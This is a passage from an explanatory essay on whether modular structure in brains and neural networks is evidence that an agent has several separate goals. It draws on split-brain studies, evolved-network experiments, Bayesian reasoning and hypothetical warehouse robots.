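A single value signal could be the result of several drives, so finding one doesn't show that people have unified motives. In Dulberg and colleagues' agent, four networks with separate rewards fed one arbiter, and a researcher who recorded only the arbiter would have found a single total for each action. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (2010), Kable and Glimcher themselves describe the value areas as a "final common pathway" to choice, which leaves open how many different things contributed to the values that come together there.

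A single signal can also produce inconsistent choices. The 2010 paper proposes that people discount each reward from the date of the soonest one on offer, instead of from today. Suppose Ana has a k of 0.02 per day and can have $20 in 60 days or $30 in 90 days. The $20 is the soonest reward, so it keeps its full value, and the $30 is a further 30 days away:

30 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 30) = $18.75

Ana chooses the $20. Now someone adds a third option, $1 today. Both of the other rewards lose value, because the starting point has moved to today:

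20 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 60) = $9.09

30 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 90) = $10.71

Ana now chooses the $30. If the formula holds for three options as well as two, the offer of a dollar she doesn't want has reversed her choice between the $20 and the $30. The same brain areas could represent the values throughout, and one formula would produce them, but no fixed ranking of the $20 and the $30 would fit her choices.

Finding two systems in the brain would not have proved disunity either. The switch from $10 today to $11 in a year and a day follows from the formula βδᵗu, which one system could calculate as easily as two systems could calculate half each. In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Louie measured the preferences of 10 people over at least 576 choices each. The choices departed from both standard theory and models of inner conflict. Evidence about whether someone's preferences are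 consistent has to come from choices like these, which a brain scan may then help to explain.

### What happens when surgeons cut the connection

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. In some early patients, they also cut the smaller bundles that link the hemispheres. The operation makes the brain far more modular structurally within a few hours, so it is about as direct a medical test as there is of whether separate wiring creates separate motives.

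Each hemisphere receives most of its information about sight and touch from the opposite side and controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually controls speech. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues used these facts to test the hemispheres separately. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic results. Patients could name an object that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they seemed unaware of it but could still pick out the matching object with the left hand. When the word "Texas" appeared on the left, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and could not explain why.

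Many scientists concluded that the operation had left two conscious agents in one skull, and that only one of them could speak. Such cases understandably appeal to Kurzban and others who argue for a divided self.

### Hands that work against each other

*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear but find one hand reaching for something else. These cases are the most vivid evidence for rival motives. If this happened to someone every day for years, it would be hard not to think that each hemisphere had its own plans.

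According to de Haan and colleagues, the reported conflicts in split-brain patients are anecdotal and mostly date from soon after surgery. Otherwise, patients behave in a socially ordinary way and say they feel unchanged. They add that nobody has systematically observed patients' behaviour outside the laboratory in much detail, so it is hard to say what share of patients have such conflicts, and milder ones could have gone unrecorded.

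Even a clear conflict between hands may not be a conflict between goals. Suppose only the right hemisphere has the information that the blue shirt is stained. One hand could reach for the white shirt and the other for the blue one, although both movements serve the aim of wearing something clean. A hand may also grasp whatever is nearest because the patient has lost some control over it. To find evidence of rival goals, a researcher would have to give both hemispheres the same information and see whether the hands still worked towards different outcomes.

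Patients describe the wayward hand as an annoying movement problem and do not report a second personality taking over. This is some evidence against two sets of goals, but it is limited because patients' spoken reports come from the hemisphere that controls speech. If the other hemisphere had its own aims, patients might be unable to talk about them.

In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) came closer to questioning the silent hemisphere directly. Their patient P.S., a teenage boy, had enough language in his right hemisphere to answer questions by arranging letters with his left hand. He said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman, but when the researchers asked his right hemisphere, he spelled out "automobile race" with his left hand. This evidence bears on motives, but one answer from one unusual patient can't support much. Many teenagers with intact brains would also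 like to be racing drivers but expect to do something else. To have had rival sets of goals, P.S. would have had to pursue racing with his left hand while the rest of him studied drafting.

### Divided perception and the replies

*Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged the classic picture after extensive tests of two patients. The patients could not compare an object on the left with one on the right, as the standard account predicts. But wherever something appeared in the visual field, they could report its presence, and they could locate and identify it well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were highly confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

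Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that the hemispheres could be exchanging information in other ways. Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and connections deep in the brain may carry crude information about where things are. The hemispheres might also use "cross-cueing", in which one hemisphere causes a slight movement of the eyes or face and the other uses it as a signal.

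Their best example is a patient known as LB, who could say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left. He took steadily longer to answer as the numbers got larger. LB explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". A researcher who recorded only whether LB was right would have thought the number had passed directly from one hemisphere to the other.

Another patient, JW, shows how two sources of information can look like one. When "bow" appeared on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never the food.

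Pinto's team objected that cross-cueing should take time, whereas their patient pointed about as quickly with either hand. Volz and colleagues answered that these patients had been practising it for years, and that Pinto's team hadn't reported how long the spoken answers took. They also cited tasks in which patients do better than other people. In one, patients found a target about twice as fast when the search display was divided between the two halves of the visual field as when it was all on one side, while people with intact brains were no faster.

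De Haan, Pinto, Hillyard and others from both sides of the dispute wrote the 2020 review together. They agreed that there was not enough evidence to decide whether a patient has one consciousness or two, and suggested that the answer may lie in between. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues again argued that conscious processes remain unified.

### Separate information in the service of shared goals

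We can address the question about motives without first answering the one about consciousness. Two streams of experience could serve the same goals, just as two people carrying a sofa may each see only one end of it but both want it upstairs. A single stream can also contain conflicting goals, such as a dieter's desires to lose weight and to eat dessert.

In these experiments, the patients' two hemispheres mostly seem to cooperate. Joe once had to name a number that appeared on his left. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the number was higher or lower, until he got it right. De Haan and colleagues note that he may have known the number all along and only had trouble saying it. But even if his hemispheres were acting as two separate players, both were trying to reach the right answer.

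The same is true of cross-cueing. LB's counting would have been useless if his right hemisphere had produced misleading signals. Volz and colleagues argue for two streams of consciousness, but their explanation of normal behaviour depends on the two hemispheres helping each other. This is a good reason to think that the patient's goals are largely shared, even though their side of the debate sees the patient as most divided.

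This evidence is limited because the experiments mostly asked patients to identify things, and few gave the two hemispheres a reason to want different outcomes. The hemispheres could cooperate on identification tasks and still have different goals. A better test would offer each hemisphere a choice between the same real rewards, repeat the offers on different days, and record whether the hemispheres' preferences differed by more than one person's preferences ordinarily vary.

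If the preferences did turn out to be similar, the corpus callosum might have little to do with it. Cutting it leaves the patient with a great deal that could keep motives together:

- **One body.** When blood sugar falls, it falls for both hemispheres, and food in either hand relieves the same hunger. The patient also has only one pair of legs, so a plan to go to work and a plan to stay in bed can't both succeed.
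- **One history.** The hemispheres spent years connected to each other before the operation. They developed in the same family and took part in learning the same habits, friendships and dislikes, and it would be surprising if an operation erased these.
- **One lower brain.** The surgery leaves the structures beneath the cortex intact. They include the hypothalamus, which helps to regulate hunger and thirst, and the superior colliculus, which combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both.

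Given these shared sources, a patient's steady character after surgery doesn't show that connections between the hemispheres are unimportant to motives, since those connections may have helped form that character before the operation. The shared sources also make the operation a poor model for a system whose parts were separate from the beginning. People born without a corpus callosum never had the years of shared wiring, but they too have one body to feed and one lower brain.

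## Common errors, and what structure can support as evidence

The split-brain patients might tempt someone to conclude that one body guarantees one goal. But a person with one body and an intact brain can plan every evening to work the next day and then play instead. Several mistakes of this kind recur when people reason from structure to motives, and each relies on a premise that fails in at least one known case:

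| Error | Premise that fails | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a function as a goal | A part that does a job seeks the result for its own sake | Language and navigation areas of the brain |
| Treating opposition as a conflict of interest | Parts that push in opposite directions serve different ends | Insulin and glucagon |
| Treating mixed units as an absence of modules | Functions that share units cannot come apart | The tanh networks |
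| Treating one loss as one goal | A network trained on one number seeks one thing | The maze network |
| Treating one body as one goal | Whoever has one body has one settled ranking | The procrastinator |
| Treating a part's goal as the whole's | The whole seeks whatever a part's reward favours | The rabbit whose arbiter had its own reward |
| Treating the whole's goal as each part's | Every part ranks outcomes as the whole does | The committee that adds up scores |

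Training on a single number doesn't show that a network has one goal, since the maze network was trained that way and had two destinations. The conclusion may well still be true of another network trained on a single number.

Someone who avoids every error in the table can still mistake modularity for strong evidence about how many goals a network has. The evidence is weak because networks also become modular for reasons unrelated to their number of goals.

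### Why networks become modular

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides explanations of how modularity evolves into two classes. In one, modules give an organism a direct advantage, such as robustness or faster adaptation. In the other, they are a side effect of something else. An organism with a single goal could develop modules in either way.

Modularity may be a side effect of the need to save on wiring. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. The neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested in 1899 that this pressure might make brains modular. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the idea in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* by evolving small simulated networks.

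Each network took input from a "retina" of eight pixels, each on or off, so there were 256 possible pictures. Certain patterns in the left four pixels counted as an object, and so did certain patterns in the right four. The correct output was yes if there was an object on both sides and no otherwise. Every run started with random networks and lasted 25,000 generations, with a population of 1,000. Fitter networks tended to leave more copies, and random mutations added, removed or altered connections.

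In 50 runs, selection favoured accuracy alone. In another 50, it also favoured less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. Squaring penalises long connections disproportionately, since one connection of length 4 adds 16 to the total, while four of length 1 add only 4. Accuracy still mattered more, because wiring affected selection only a quarter of the time.

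The networks penalized for wiring had a median modularity Q of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the others. Splitting each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q put the left and right pixels in different groups in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The median penalized network also classified every picture correctly, while the median network without the penalty got 98% right.

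Selection in these runs favoured accuracy and low wiring cost, but the modules corresponded to the left and right halves of the picture, not to those two pressures. An investigator who took each module for a goal would count two goals, finding objects on the left and finding objects on the right. Yet a network gained nothing from finding an object on one side unless it answered the whole question correctly. The mere presence of a second pressure doesn't explain the modules, because modularity was significantly lower when Clune and colleagues replaced the wiring cost with a random number for each network to maximise.

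Modules do not have to match parts of the task. In another test, the networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Penalizing wiring still made the networks more modular than selecting for accuracy alone did, though less so than in the original task.

A penalty on connections can also produce something that looks like a chain of command. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports that simulated networks evolved modules made of smaller modules when connections were penalized. Without the penalty, they did not evolve a hierarchy, even when the task had one. A hierarchy of modules can arise just because it needs fewer connections, so finding one does not show that a network has the executive Fodor wanted.

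Changing environments are another possible cause of modularity. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved networks while repeatedly switching between several tasks that combined the same subtasks in different ways. In the retina task, for example, the question might alternate between whether both sides contain an object and whether at least one does. Both questions require recognising objects on each side, and only the last step changes. The networks developed a module for each subtask and could adapt to a switch by rewiring the connections between modules.

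Clune and colleagues found that a wiring cost on a fixed task produced about as much modularity as the most effective rate of task switching did without a wiring cost. Combining the two produced more modularity than either did alone.

Researchers in this field call the tasks "goals" and the subtasks "subgoals", so it is easy to mistake a claim about what a network computes for a claim about what it wants. In the Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals*, Kashtan compares subgoals to an organism's needs to eat, avoid predators and reproduce. The comparison helps explain why the same subtasks keep returning in new combinations. But a need to eat can be a drive, whereas recognising a pattern on the left side of a retina is only a step in answering a question. A module for either could evolve in the same way, so finding one doesn't show whether it serves a drive or a step in a computation.

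Some evidence suggests that changing environments also matter outside simulations. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, looked for a link between how variable a bacterium's environment is and how modular its metabolism is. Clune and colleagues report that the two are correlated. The correlation doesn't establish what causes what, but the example is useful because few people would mistake the separate parts of a bacterium's metabolism for separate motives.

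However, alternating tasks do not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulations in which hosts and parasites evolved against each other and the target for the gene networks kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of settings. Modules did not evolve even when the targets overlapped, with only half the genes involved having to change.

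Modules can also help one organism do several things under different conditions. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, consider gene networks that must produce a new pattern of activity while keeping an old one. For example, the same genes might have to produce one pattern in a plant's leaves and another in its roots. Modules let the new pattern evolve without disrupting the old one, even if the environment doesn't change over time.

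Even the way mutations work can affect whether a network becomes modular. *Mutation-rules and the evolution of Modularity* (2013) compares mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply it by a random number. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.01. Adding 0.1 makes it eleven times as strong, but multiplying it by 1.1 only raises it to 0.011. When mutations multiply, weak connections therefore tend to stay weak, and networks become sparse. If the task also divides into separate groups of inputs and outputs, these networks become modular, while networks evolved with additive mutations do not.

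Finally, engineers can decide where a function will go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that confines capabilities to chosen regions of a network by controlling which parts learn from which data. An engineer might use it to keep dangerous knowledge in one place so that it is easier to remove. An investigator who later found this region would learn something about the engineer's plan, but perhaps little about how many goals the network had.

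### How much a module should change our minds

If networks with one goal often have modules too, finding modules should not change our minds much. We can calculate how much using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. We divide the probability of finding modules if the network has many goals by the probability of finding them if it has one. We then multiply our original odds that the network has many goals by this likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

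In this calculation, a network has "many goals" if it has several goals and no stable rule for trading them off, and "one goal" if a single stable rule covers everything it seeks. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that 80% of networks with many goals are modular, as are 60% of networks with one goal. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33. If the odds were even before we learned that a network was modular, they are now 1.33 to 1 in favour of many goals, a probability of 1.33 ÷ 2.33, or 57%.

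Suppose we also test the network's choices and find that its trade-offs are unstable. If 70% of networks with many goals have unstable trade-offs and only 10% of those with one goal do, this finding has a likelihood ratio of 7. The odds that the network has many goals become 1.33 × 7 = 9.33 to 1, a probability of 90%. The choices alone would have given a probability of 87.5%, so the evidence from the wiring added little.

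The 60% figure for networks with one goal is not outlandish. With a penalty on wiring, 56% of Clune and colleagues' networks separated left from right, although all of them evolved to answer a single question. But these networks were tiny, and nobody has surveyed real brains and large artificial networks, as we would need to do to replace the made-up figures with real ones.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the findings are independent once we know how many goals the network has, which may be false. The self-centred advisers that never moved show that modules can make a system with a good common objective behave badly. Suppose for this reason that 30% of modular networks with one goal have unstable trade-offs, instead of 10%. The ratio for that finding then drops from 7 to 2.33, and the final probability from 90% to 76%. A researcher who finds unstable trade-offs in a modular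 network should therefore check whether its parts are making incompatible predictions before concluding that it has rival goals.

The same method applies when a network has no modules. With the original figures, 20% of networks with many goals lack modules, compared with 40% of those with one goal. Starting from even odds, finding no modules would lower the probability of many goals to 33%, which is moderate evidence for one goal. But modules may be rare in networks that have no penalty on connections. In Clune and colleagues' runs without this penalty, the left and right sides never separated, even though the task would have allowed it. If only 10% of such networks with many goals had modules, and 8% of those with one goal, finding no modules would lower the probability of many goals only from 50% to 49%. How much we can learn from an absence of modules therefore depends on whether anything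 favored modularity.

### The same behaviour from different insides

A more general objection to reasoning from structure is that different structures can produce the same behaviour. He and colleagues note that a cash register could add up prices in decimal or binary, with mechanical parts or silicon. Someone who opened one up would learn how it adds, but could already tell from its receipts that it does.

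*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two artificial networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture.

The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by networks. Users chose one or more parents from 15 pictures, and the site produced the next generation by altering the parents' networks. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Symmetrical shapes appeared first, then something like a face, and later the skull.

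Kumar and colleagues rebuilt this network in a standard layered form that performs the same calculations. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull. The two networks produced effectively identical pictures.

The two networks differed internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and different neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides did not seem to become symmetrical until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network could make the mouth taller or make the skull wink while leaving the rest intact, whereas changing one in the trained network usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers printed the best examples from both networks, but they also published the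 results for every weight.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's condition a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could have done, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. As the tanh networks showed, a network can look disordered when single units are examined because its order lies along other directions. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues tried a different set of directions for the activity and also changed many weights at once in random directions, but the trained network's skull image still became distorted in a disorderly way.

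Counting parts is also an unreliable way to count goals because a fractured network can have several mechanisms for one function. Kumar and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. Given three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine in all three. They suspect that the model had one mechanism for adding stationery and another for adding birds, which would be two parts for one function. Six trials are not much evidence, though, and the later GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They point out that this improvement doesn't show whether GPT-4 has a single way of adding or many separate ones that together handle more cases.

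On Dennett's view, two agents that matched as closely as the skulls do would have the same goals, however messy one of them was inside. Someone who looks for goals in internal representations could disagree, but comparing the architectures would not reveal a difference, because they are the same.

### What structure can predict

The usual reply is that internal structure matters when conditions change, but here that is true only if someone alters the weights or trains the network further. The picture of the skull already shows each network's output for every input it can receive, so looking inside can't help us predict what either network will draw. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can match in everything we observe and still differ once someone intervenes.

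Suppose two agents both value a unit of food at 3 and a unit of water at 2, in both a kitchen and a garden. One agent uses a single mechanism to value food everywhere. The other uses a separate mechanism in each place, and the two happen to agree. Both agents choose food over water in both places, and no test of their present choices would distinguish them.

Someone then retrains both agents in the kitchen until they value food there at only 1. The first agent starts to prefer water in the garden as well. The second still prefers food in the garden, because the training did not change the mechanism it uses there. It now ranks food and water differently in the two places, although its needs are the same in both. Its structure would have helped us predict how easily its goals could diverge, but it did not show that they were already divided.

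Most real networks also meet inputs that nobody has tried, and looking inside a network can help predict how it will handle them, even if its weights stay the same. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when language models would answer correctly on tasks that involved manipulating symbols, retrieving facts and following instructions. For unfamiliar kinds of input, methods based on features that cause a model's answers gave better predictions than methods based on features chosen without regard to cause.

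Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that contains Kyoto. If it does so by first identifying Japan, a researcher can check whether "Japan" is active inside the model. If it is, the answer is more likely to be right. This check relies on a known step in the calculation, which a map of densely connected groups might not show. Huang and colleagues also predicted whether answers would be correct, and a model could answer correctly in pursuit of many different goals.

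Structural modularity by itself can predict some things, such as how quickly a network adapts. Clune and colleagues evolved networks to detect whether there were objects on both sides of a simulated retina. Once the networks did this perfectly, the task changed to detecting whether there was an object on either side. Networks evolved with a wiring cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those evolved without one. When the order of the tasks was reversed, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The wiring cost still applied after the change, so it may explain part of the difference. The two tasks also shared the same subtasks, which is when we would most expect modules to help.

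All these predictions are about skills, and a skill can serve any number of goals. Even if we know that a network will adapt quickly to a new question, we don't know whether answering that question will be one of its goals.

### What to add before drawing a conclusion

Structure can support a conclusion about goals when we also have answers to four questions:

1. What does each part learn from?
2. How does the arbiter combine the parts' recommendations?
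3. Do trade-offs stay stable across contexts?
4. What happens when someone changes one part's reward or weight?

Separate groups of units are stronger evidence of separate goals if they learned from separate rewards. Even then, a group's reward is only a clue to its goal, as the CoinRun agent shows. We also need to know whether the group learned to get more of its reward or only to predict it.

The same parts can make a unified system or a divided one depending on the arbiter's rule, as with the three drives. An integrated network may have no separate arbiter to examine, in which case a researcher has to work out the rule from the network's choices.

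To test whether trade-offs are stable, a researcher can look for the point of balance, where an animal chooses each of two options equally often. She might offer it 2 units of water against varying amounts of food. If the point of balance is 3 units of food in one room, it should also be about 3 in another room, or when she presents the options in a different order. The animal should waver at that point, since neither option is clearly better. But a large shift in the point would be evidence of instability, so long as the animal's hunger, thirst and information about the options had not changed.

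Changing one part of the reward can show whether a network seeks something for its own sake or only as a means. If an agent gathers keys only to open chests, it should lose interest in keys when chests stop being worth anything. If it keeps gathering them, keys may have become a goal in themselves. But right after the change, the agent may keep gathering keys from habit, because it has not yet learned that chests are worthless. Retraining it long enough to break the habit may change its goals too. It therefore also helps to look for situations that require no retraining because the means is already useless, as it was for the agent that gathered every key before opening its last chest.

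Reducing the arbiter's weight on a part avoids some of this trouble, because it needs no new learning. If one rule governs the whole system, halving the weight on food should double the amount of food that balances 2 units of water, from 3 to 6, in every room. This assumes that the value of food is proportional to its amount. With a drive function like the one Yoshida and colleagues use, the new balance point would be different, but the rule would still predict it.

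### Two robots with the same wiring diagram

Suppose two warehouse robots deliver parcels and recharge at a dock. Their networks are wired identically, each with two groups of units and few connections between the groups. Damage to one group stops the robot from delivering, and damage to the other stops it from recharging properly, so both robots are modular in structure and in function.

In robot A, one group learned from a reward for parcels and the other from a reward for battery charge. Each learned to get as much of its own reward as it could, and the group with the stronger output at a given moment steers. The engineers measure the robot's trade-offs and find that it will give up two parcels for 10 points of charge in the north aisle, but will give up 10 points of charge for one parcel in the south aisle. The distances, deadlines and battery level are the same in both aisles, and the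 engineers have checked that both groups have accurate information about them. Someone could lead the robot from north to south, making one trade in each aisle, and leave it with one fewer parcel and no extra charge.

The engineers then switch off the reward for parcels and let the robot learn again. It stops delivering but keeps recharging, and when they block its usual route to the dock, it finds another. When they set the dock to work only after a delivery, the robot starts delivering again, so it had still been able to deliver but had no reason to. Together with the wiring, these results support the conclusion that robot A has two goals and no common rule for trading them off.

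Robot B earns a reward only for delivering parcels. One group plans deliveries, and the other learned to forecast how long the battery will last. The planning group uses the forecast to choose whatever will lead to the most deliveries. Suppose each delivery uses 10 points of charge and the robot has 40 points left. It goes to the charging dock first if it has six parcels to deliver, but drives past the dock if it has three. It does the same in both aisles and in a warehouse it has never seen.

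When the engineers switch off the reward for parcels and retrain robot B, it stops both delivering and recharging. In another test, they leave the reward alone but make the forecast always show a full battery. The robot never visits the dock and runs flat while carrying a parcel. It has lost information it needed, and there is no reason to think that charging was ever a goal in itself. These results support the conclusion that robot B has a single goal, which both groups serve.

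A third robot could fall between the two, with separate rewards for parcels and charge, as robot A has, but an arbiter that adds their values. It would recharge even with nothing left to deliver, but 10 points of charge would be worth the same number of parcels in every aisle. We could say it has two goals because it seeks two things, or one because it chooses between them by a single rule.

The engineers could not tell from the wiring diagram which robot they had, but the diagram did make their tests easier to run. Because few connections joined the two groups, they could change the battery forecast with little risk of disturbing the part that planned deliveries. In a network as tangled as the trained skull, the same change might also have altered the robot's routes, its estimates of distance and its handling of parcels. If the robot had then stopped visiting the dock, the engineers would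 have had trouble saying why.
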